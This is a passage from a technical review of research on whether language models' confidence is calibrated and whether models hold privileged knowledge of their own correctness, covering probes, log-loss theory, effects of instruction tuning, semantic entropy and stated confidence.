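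The subtraction can also overstate the model's awareness of itself. Llama represents questions better than sBERT does, and its representation may capture that a name is obscure where sBERT's cannot. The name's obscurity is a feature of the question that any well-read observer could see, but the formula counts it as self-awareness.

A stronger question-only predictor can eliminate the model's apparent contribution altogether. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used a large commercial text-embedding model from OpenAI, which does the same job as sBERT, for its question-only predictor. On the trivia questions used for training, this predictor beat a probe on the answering model's activations for five of six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictor's AUROC was 0.852 and the probe's was 0.804, so Seo and colleagues' formula would give the model a negative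 contribution. The probe was deliberately simple, using only the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, and a more complex one might have closed the gap.

The ranking changed when the researchers tested both methods on new subjects without retraining. On questions about the locations of cities, the birth years of notable people and Olympic medals, the probe outperformed the question-only predictor in 17 of 18 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B on cities, the probe had an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.672 for the question-only predictor. This is strong evidence that the question-only predictor had learned patterns particular to the trivia set, while the activations contained something more general. Neither method did much better than chance on school mathematics problems.

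However, more general information may also be available to someone outside the model. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the probe gave its highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Anyone who had heard of both men could have guessed that the model would answer those questions correctly.

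## The view that calibration is a by-product of learning to predict text

A base model learns only to predict the next token of a text, yet its token confidence often comes close to its accuracy, as the GPT-4 base model's did on academic questions. On the by-product view, learning to predict text produces this calibration. A systematically overconfident model could predict text slightly better just by lowering its confidence, and training tends to find such easy improvements.

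### Why the training loss favours calibration

At each step of training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *log loss*, also called cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.36 if that probability was 0.7 and 1.20 if it was 0.3.

Suppose a model often has to choose between two tokens and gives its favourite 70%, but the favourite comes next only 60% of the time. Its average loss in these cases is

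$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, the lowest that any single confidence can reach here. The model only has to give 60% wherever it would have given 70%. It doesn't need to identify which of its predictions are wrong, and its top prediction will still be wrong 40% of the time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the same argument in terms of slopes. If a single factor scales all of the model's high probabilities up or down together, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor equals the gap between confidence and frequency, which here is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. As long as the slope isn't zero, adjusting the factor reduces the loss, so a model that has finished training should have little of this gap left. Kalai and colleagues stress that such a model still makes mistakes. If 20%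 of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved a general version for yes-or-no predictions. It covers log loss, the Brier score and every other loss that a forecaster can minimise only by giving the true probability. Under any of these, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs, such as changing every 70% to 60%, would lower its expected loss. A predictor can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible, as Model A did by giving every answer 60%.

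The result does not show that training will find the relabelling. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, minimises log loss but can only fit an S-shaped curve, and Błasiok and colleagues give an example where the best such curve is badly miscalibrated. A deep network is more flexible because a few extra layers could carry out most simple relabellings. It also has to reduce its loss on new data, not just on its training data. Earlier image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, and many were miscalibrated on new images. Language models are trained on so much text that the two losses are nearly the same. These last points are plausible explanations but have not been proved.

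### From tokens to meanings

If the answer to a question is a single letter, calibrated token probabilities are enough for the model's confidence in its answer to be calibrated. Calibration is harder for free-form answers, because the training loss is not defined over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple asked whether models are nevertheless calibrated over meanings.

They write the grouping behind sampling confidence as a function *B*, which puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the same group. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

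$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* is a possible answer and *k* is a group. Sampling confidence is the probability of the largest group. The model is calibrated over these groups if, among questions where the largest group has a probability of, say, 70%, that group is correct 70% of the time.

Suppose the model gives the largest group of answers a probability of 70%, but that group is right only 60% of the time. The model could correct this by multiplying the probability of every answer in the group by 9/14 and then rescaling. The group's total falls from 70% to 45%, the other answers keep their 30%, and dividing by the new total of 75% gives 60% and 40%. Different wordings of "Paris" keep the same relative probabilities. This reduces log loss by 0.023 per question, as in the two-token case.

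Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over the groups exactly when no correction of this kind, with one factor for each level of confidence, would lower its log loss. They call this second property *local loss optimality*. The theorem holds for any grouping, even a pointless one such as sorting answers by length.

Applying the theorem to real models requires two further assumptions, neither fully proved. The first is that training leaves a base model with no correction that it could easily have learned. An earlier theorem supports this for an idealised kind of training. The second is that the corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers. The team proved only that a small circuit added to such a model could compute the corrected probabilities. This is a weaker result because a network may be able to represent a correction without ever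 learning it.

### Predicting its own answer

Self-prediction matters because the model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of its first token before it has written the rest of the answer. In this invented example, the correction lowers the probability of an answer meaning "Paris" from 70% to 60%.

| First token | Original probability | Chance the answer will mean "Paris" | Corrected probability |
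|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 40% | 100% | 34.3% |
| "The" | 50% | 60% | 52.4% |
| "Lyon" | 10% | 0% | 13.3% |

"Paris" should become less likely and "Lyon" more likely, which is simple. But "The" could begin either "The capital is Paris" or "The capital is Lyon". To adjust the probability of "The" by the right amount, the model needs to estimate the 60% in the third column, which means predicting its own next few words. Nothing in the table depends on whether Paris is the right answer.

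The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can check whether it learns this easily without using an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues had models answer each of a set of school mathematics problems 50 times. They then trained a small add-on to each model (a LoRA adapter) to produce the same distribution of final answers directly from the question. They used five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of response: a word or phrase, a full sentence, and written reasoning followed by an answer.

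The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on closely matched its answers. The match was poor for responses with written reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences, and these combinations also had high calibration error. This agrees with the theory, but there were only 15 combinations, all from one model family and one dataset. Much of the correlation may reflect the difference between responses with and without written reasoning.

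### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

The main experiment was much broader, with over 650 tests. It covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families (the paper's text has "Gemini" for Gemma). Two of the four datasets were mathematical, one with school word problems and one mostly with competition problems. The other two were TriviaQA and OpenAI's SimpleQA. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and compared the share in the largest group with whether that group was right.

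Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error had no visible relation to their accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, though they answer far fewer questions correctly. A model can evidently be calibrated on questions it mostly gets wrong, provided its answers to them vary enough.

Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Written reasoning also upset the calibration of base models on mathematics, although the same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered at once. The theory had predicted this, because a model usually can't tell what its final answer will be before it has done the working. The errors were in the direction of underconfidence. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often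 had only a modest share of the samples. (Studies that find better calibration after written reasoning mostly measure stated confidence, which is a different signal.)

Nakkiran and colleagues changed their account of instruction tuning between versions of the paper. In the first version, from November 2025, they attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", meaning tuning by reinforcement learning. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they write that "instruction-tuning procedures" systematically break calibration. The new wording describes the tests better, since the tuned models had gone through a variety of procedures, but it is broader than the theory. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, still uses log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to harm calibration if the examples resemble the test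 questions.

The paper separates the procedures by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* also reports much better calibration after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, even on unfamiliar data, though supervised fine-tuning improved performance less.

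### Semantic entropy

Sampling confidence uses only the largest group of answers. A related measure, *semantic entropy*, uses all of them:

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k \pi_x(k)\,\ln \pi_x(k)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the answers spread across different meanings. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, its semantic entropy is 0.67. If it gives one answer 60% of the time and four others 10% each, its semantic entropy is 1.23, although sampling confidence is 60% in both cases.

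Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, on one attempt and "KRAS G12D" on another. The team took ten answers per question and put two in the same group if each implied the other. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, scored 0.691, and P(True) scored 0.698.

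The grouping can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave the full date of a television service's launch and others only the year, which made the measured uncertainty too high. A more basic limitation is that semantic entropy misses consistent errors. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers and get an entropy of zero.

Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated as it stands, though it can discriminate well between right and wrong answers. Most of the models in the study were chat or instruction-tuned, a kind that Nakkiran and colleagues found is often overconfident, but the spread of their answers still helped to separate right from wrong. Post-training can evidently distort the scale of sampling confidence without destroying its ranking of answers.

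### Why post-training harms calibration

Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with a reward, and a reward for right answers favours different probabilities. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and the answer is A for 60 of them and B for 40. Log loss is lowest if the model gives A 60% and B 40%. Its sampled answers are then right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and its sampling confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated. If training instead gives a point for each right answer, the model scores highest by always answering A. That raises its accuracy to 60% but its sampling confidence to 100%, leaving it 40 points overconfident.

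In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about whole responses. They point out that a model can earn the maximum reward on a question by putting all its probability on one correct response. Their formal statement wrongly treats this as the only optimum, since spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward. Such certainty is harmless on training questions, where the response is correct, but it becomes a problem when the model is equally certain about new questions that resemble them.

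They also measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured like ECE but counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before this training, in a model that had already been post-trained.

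Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which the model learns to favour the preferred answer so strongly that it neglects the alternatives. Another cause is bias in the reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human judge. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that reward models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not those answers are right.

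Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also checked whether the damage to calibration comes from the training or from the chat format that tuned models normally use. They tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, and ran the tuned models with and without the format. The table gives the ECE of token confidence, calculated over all four options of each question.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
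|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised ECE by 13 percentage points and the chat format added nearly 3 more, while accuracy rose by about 5 points in total. The by-product view predicts this combination of better answers and worse calibration when training moves away from log loss. The increase in ECE was 5 points for the larger Llama but 36 for the smaller Gemma, so the details of each developer's training must matter a lot.

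Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers rarely measure calibration and so have little reason to protect it. The benchmarks' scoring explains guessing better than miscalibration, since a well-calibrated model can still guess every time.

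Developers also cannot easily use a base model to provide calibrated confidence in a reasoning model's answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried this with five Qwen3 reasoning models. It worked poorly compared with measuring the agreement among 100 of each reasoning model's own answers. Training calibrates a base model on text like its training data, and another model's long chain of reasoning may be quite different from that text.

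### Between surface patterns and reasons

The theory requires a model to predict its own answers, which takes more than a surface cue. A table of past accuracies can show that a model gets 70% of geography questions right, but not that it will probably answer "Paris" to a particular question, or which opening words lead to that answer. The model need not have privileged access to this information, since anyone can estimate the distribution of its answers by asking it the question 50 times.

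Under this theory, a model can also be calibrated without knowing why an answer is right. Two models could give "Paris" the same 70%, one because the word often appears near "capital of France" and the other because it has weighed some evidence, and the theory would treat them alike. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, notes that a model needs an outside source of truth to tell whether its answers are correct. In pretraining, that source is the text, so where most of the text repeats a misconception, the model can match the text and still be confidently wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues apply their theory only to questions that resemble the training data. They say that TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, does not meet this condition, so miscalibration there would be consistent with the theory.

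The theory also allows calibration to depend on surface patterns. To be calibrated on trivia and on mathematics separately, a model must be able to tell the two kinds of question apart, which is easy. More generally, Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model should match the true distribution on every feature that is easy for it to learn. Some of those features may be reasons, and others may be as shallow as a question's subject. Calibration errors should remain where the relevant feature is hard to learn, which could explain the hidden regions of miscalibration that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in base models.

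The argument also weakens as the text gets longer, because the model trains on human text but has to continue its own. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured base models' uncertainty as they wrote and their log loss on human text, which should match. The models' uncertainty rose well above their log loss as they wrote more, probably because one odd token leads to text unlike anything in training. Larger models were hardly better on encyclopedia articles and stories. If the estimated rate of improvement for such text holds, cutting the error to a tenth could take ten billion times as much data.

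Finally, the theory concerns the probabilities a model assigns to answers, not the confidence it states. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their base models for a percentage on each option in turn, the average ECE was 0.39, compared with 0.06 for token confidence. Three of every four options were wrong, so a habit of giving high numbers raised the ECE, but the gap is still very large. Learning to predict text can therefore explain why a base model's answer probabilities are calibrated, but not how a model such as Gemma arrives at a rating for an answer it has already given.

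## Whether a model knows something about its own correctness that others cannot see

Xiao and colleagues trained models to predict whether each other's answers were correct, and found that models had no clear advantage in predicting their own correctness. But models tend to fail on the same questions, and this overlap could hide any privileged knowledge a model has about itself.

### How agreement between models hides self-knowledge

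Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on 40, only X is right on ten, and only Y is right on the other ten. Someone who knew only which questions Y would get right could predict X's results with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8 by assuming they matched Y's. On the 20 questions where the models differ, those predictions would all be wrong, and their AUROC would be 0.

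This overlap can also help a probe on Y's activations. If the probe detects whether Y can answer a question correctly, it will predict X's correctness fairly well, and a probe on X's own activations may do no better even if it detects something peculiar to X. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested their probes separately on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

The study used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and checked the results on the larger Qwen3 32B. It used three factual datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). It recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, and trained probes to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and the others used those of a different model reading the same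 question. All the probes were trained on the target's results, so if Gemma was the target, a probe on Llama's activations could also learn that Gemma is weak on sport.

The table gives the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers.

| Target | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
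|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Across all questions, only Gemma had an advantage in predicting its own correctness. Among the three smaller models, Gemma's activations were usually also the best for predicting other models' correctness, so they may simply represent questions better. On questions where two models disagreed, all four models had a small but statistically significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The results for Mintaka were less consistent, ranging from no advantage for Qwen3 32B to 0.032 for Llama. There was no advantage on MATH. On GSM1K, probes using another model's activations often did better, though each pair of the smaller models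 disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is the share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the target's own probe closes. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the best outside probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, so a gain of 0.034 closes nearly 7% of the remaining 0.50.

The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onwards, as would be expected if it came from retrieving facts. Models store somewhat different facts, so a model's own activations may show whether it has retrieved a fact, which another model's activations can't show. In a mathematics problem, the model still has to do the working, and whether it will make a mistake may not yet be settled when the probe is applied.

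Activations recorded after a model starts reasoning can contain information about its correctness beyond how difficult the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain any difference between them. Activations early in the reasoning could still be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the study did not test whether another model could do this equally well by reading the same reasoning.

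### Whether the test creates its own gap

Testing only on disagreements removes one bias but may introduce another. Suppose Y's activations show exactly whether Y will succeed, while X's show only how hard the question is for models in general. Since X and Y usually agree, a probe trained to predict X's success from Y's activations will learn to predict Y's success instead. On the disagreements, X fails whenever Y succeeds, so this probe's AUROC is 0. The probe on X's own activations scores about 0.5, because general difficulty does not show which of the two models will fail. X then seems to have a large advantage in predicting itself, although its activations contain nothing specific to X.

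One way to check for this is to compare the target's own probe with chance. The published figures imply that on the TriviaQA disagreements, the average AUROC was about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and about 0.50 for Llama's. Since 0.50 is chance, Llama's advantage may have come entirely from outside probes that scored below chance. At the best layer, every model's own probe was above chance on all three factual datasets, with AUROCs of roughly 0.53 to 0.61, though choosing the best of six or seven layers inflates such scores a little. The activations seem to contain a little information specific to the model.

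The mathematics results are some evidence that the test does not create the gap. Ashuach and colleagues selected disagreements on MATH in the same way and found no gap, so selecting them this way does not always produce one. This evidence would be stronger if models' activations were clearly informative about their own success in mathematics. If they are not, the outside probe has no misleading signal to rely on, and the gap would be absent on MATH even if the selection had created it on TriviaQA.

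In an appendix, the researchers consider a related objection, that disagreements are harder questions, which might favour the target's own probe. They reply that harder questions should hurt all the probes about equally, whereas the outside probes lost much more. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about difficulty, but it does not address the misleading signal, which would also hurt the outside probes more.

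Even so, the misleading signal can't explain the gap unless at least one model has privileged knowledge. In the example, Y's activations contain information about Y that X's do not. It is unclear how much of this knowledge there is and which models have it.

Comparing two models' confidence in themselves avoids the problem, because neither score relies on the other model's success. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with two models of the same design and size, trained on different text. On TriviaQA, only the first model answered 650 of the questions correctly, and only the second answered another 826 correctly. Each model's average P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it could answer, was 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions that only it got right.

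That difference could have come from training, since each model had learned P(IK) from its own results. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's results. The second model predicted its own results better than the first model predicted them (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted the first model's results equally well (both 0.863).

A similar comparison in image recognition also found a modest signal. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection...*, studied models that draw a box around a described object. In 60.8% of cases where one model was right and another had boxed the wrong object, a measure based on each model's own activations correctly identified which had erred, compared with 50% by chance.

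### Recall and truth

Much of what the probes in *Masked by Consensus* detect seems to be the model's familiarity with the names in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept about three quarters of their advantage over chance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and about half on Mintaka. A model is more likely to recall something when a name is familiar, but what it recalls may be false.

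In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied this difference with 12,293 unfinished sentences about people and things. They blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if it depended heavily on the name. For example, a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may give Chicago as his birthplace. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston has no such association, so its answer for her birthplace can only be a guess.

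The table shows how well three signals separated Llama 3 8B's right answers from each kind of error, as AUROCs.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token confidence | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe was very good at detecting guesses but much worse at detecting false associations. Popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views that anyone can look up, was nearly as good at detecting guesses. False associations resembled right answers partly because the researchers defined them as wrong answers that relied on the name as much as right answers typically do. However, they also resembled right answers in tests that did not use attention.

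Refusal training had the same difficulty. After Cheang and colleagues taught Llama to refuse questions it would otherwise guess at, it refused 82% of new questions of this kind but only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had been getting right. Training it directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate to only 33%.

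These results fit a limited kind of privileged knowledge, in which a model's activations indicate whether it has recalled something but give little information about whether it is true. The model doesn't need to evaluate its answer to have this knowledge. Both studies probed activations before the model answered, and Gemma could reject about a third of its own wrong answers when it saw them afterwards. But other models can also read an answer once it is written. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) found that a smaller outside model was slightly better at locating where false passages began than a probe on the activations of Mistral, which had written them (scores of 0.242 and 0.221).

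### Predicting behaviour and predicting correctness

The best-known evidence for privileged knowledge concerns what a model will say. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The researchers trained each model on its own responses, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new tasks.

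Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted them with only 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own responses better than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%), so the difference can't be due to one model being more capable. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although this training included no predictions.

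Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then works out the property they asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the main character of a story, since they could hardly simulate a long response in one step. In one test, Llama's predictions after training also reflected how often it gave each response, with an average error of 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for another model's predictions. A model that can predict the spread of its own answers has the ability that Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration requires.

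Predicting whether an answer is correct is harder for a model than predicting the answer itself because, as Binder and colleagues note, correctness depends on the truth about the question, which the model can't access directly. A model that simulates its answer about Obama's birthplace can predict that it would answer "Chicago", but the simulation doesn't show that this is wrong. The model could still base its confidence on how much its simulated answers vary, though an outsider could estimate that variation too.

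Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) add that simulation would give a model privileged access without a separate process that represents its own states. They also show why such studies need a control given only the input. In two earlier studies, models had predicted labels derived from their own activations, apparently by introspection, but simple classifiers given only the input did about as well or better.

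Later attempts to find a self-advantage have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* repeated the comparison with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, asking whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. After training on about 24,000 examples, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage. But *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6 27B to answer questions about the original's behaviour, and other models trained on the same data did substantially worse. That study was about catching misbehaviour, so its result may not apply to factual mistakes.

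Even if a model has privileged knowledge, it may not use it when asked about itself. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognised better. Their rankings had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely known the names were among models in general. Among names a model demonstrably knew, its ranking had almost no correlation with its own record on those names.

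### What would settle the matter for larger models

The largest model in Ashuach and colleagues' study has 32 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. One reason to expect less privileged knowledge in those models is that they have difficulty with the same things. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied twelve model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and found that only about 4% of the reliable variation in a model's accuracy across subjects was specific to that model. But two models with the same accuracy in history may still answer different history questions correctly, so privileged knowledge has to be tested on individual questions.

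A good test would use pairs of large models that are about equally capable but trained on different text, as Kadavath and colleagues did on a small scale. Researchers would need access to the models' activations, which only the developers can provide for closed models. They could weight the training and test questions so that one model's result gives no information about the other's, and an outside probe would then gain nothing by predicting its own model's success. The target model's own probe would also have to beat chance and a strong predictor given only the question.

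The answer key would need careful checking, because as models improve, a larger share of their apparent disagreements will be grading mistakes. *Would this change your answer?* found that Qwen3.5 397B rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently on MMLU, and that when it did, the answer key often seemed to be wrong. A useful test would therefore need thousands of hard questions with reliable answers.

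The experiment should also compare the probes before and after each model answers. If large models had an advantage only before answering, it would probably come from knowing what they can recall. An advantage that remained after the outside model read the same answer would be better evidence that a model can assess its own answers in a way others cannot.

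## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness, commitment or wording

A user usually sees only the confidence a model states, not its activations. That stated confidence could track how likely the answer is to be correct, how likely the model is to stand by the answer, or unrelated details of wording. The first two are hard to separate because models tend to stand by answers that are more likely to be correct, so stated confidence that tracked only the second would still partly predict correctness.

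### Predicting the decision to abstain

To separate the two, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapts a two-stage task from rodent experiments. The rodent chooses left or right according to which odour in a mixture is stronger, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again.

In the first stage of the adapted task, the model answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates its confidence. It is not told that another decision will follow. In the second stage, the model sees its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't know".

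Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence signal on the same questions. The first is the usual one, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The second is the chance that an answer the model committed to had higher confidence than one it withheld. The gap is the second minus the first, and it should be small if the signal helped to predict the decision only because it tracked correctness.

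The first tests used four models that did not reason in writing (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, which makes eight combinations.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap, range | Gap, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labelled levels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
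| Token confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence was a much better predictor of what the model would do than of whether its answer was right. Token confidence predicted both about equally well. The median for the 0-to-100 scale excludes Gemma 4 on one test, where more than 98% of its ratings were 100.

The models' decisions about whether to abstain were only weakly related to correctness. Every model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but by only 3 to 22 percentage points.

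### Two explanations for the gap

Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 60% and gives the rest. Its ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly they predict correctness.

Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict and examining the remainder. The argument is that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder is noise and should predict nothing. If it also contains a separate component of commitment, the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness.

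The results matched the second pattern. For the ten-level ratings, the remainder predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. The reverse test removed from token confidence whatever stated confidence could predict, and what was left still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

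This is good evidence that stated confidence adds almost nothing to token confidence as a guide to correctness in these models. It is weaker evidence for a separate component of commitment, because the argument assumes that the noise enters only when the model writes its rating, and the noise could already be in the estimate. The model in the earlier example adds 20 points to its confidence whenever its answer is a famous person. If it uses that inflated estimate both to rate the answer and later to decide whether to commit, the remainder will predict its decisions and not its correctness, even though both the rating and the decision come from a poor estimate of correctness.

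In several combinations, what remained of stated confidence after subtracting token confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Kumaran treats this as evidence against the noisy-estimate explanation, but the subtraction itself could produce it. If stated and token confidence share something unrelated to correctness, subtracting token confidence can remove more information about correctness than stated confidence contained.

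A model that misjudges whether its answers are correct can therefore produce the same data as a model that reports how committed it is to them. Kumaran concedes part of this, noting that a subjective estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. The difference hardly matters to a user, since the rating is a poor guide to correctness either way. It matters more for the dispute about where confidence comes from, because only the first model's rating is an estimate of correctness.

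### Reasoning models, and what the activations predict

The gap also appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning switched on. Across four tests, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16. Token confidence is a less useful comparison here. It was available for only seven combinations, and in four of them stated confidence predicted correctness better. As in Michael and colleagues' tests, the models had probably already settled on an answer in their written reasoning.

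Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before anyone mentioned abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as combining the model's two stated ratings with its token confidence. On activations from before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstaining and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appeared once Gemma had an answer.

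The activations that predicted abstention fell into two clusters rather than along a smooth scale. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and Gemma went on to abstain on 15.3%. Gemma abstained more often when Kumaran steered it towards low stated confidence using only the part of the steering pattern not shared with token confidence. The confidence rating and the decision to abstain therefore probably draw on a common internal state, but the steering result does not show whether that state represents a willingness to commit or a mistaken belief about correctness.

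### Changing the answer while keeping the question

A more direct way to test what changes a model's stated confidence is to give it a different answer to rate. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, did this with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used up to 30 of the model's own answers for each trivia question and the four options for each multiple-choice question. They then compared the model's probability distribution over confidence ratings for one answer with its distribution for another.

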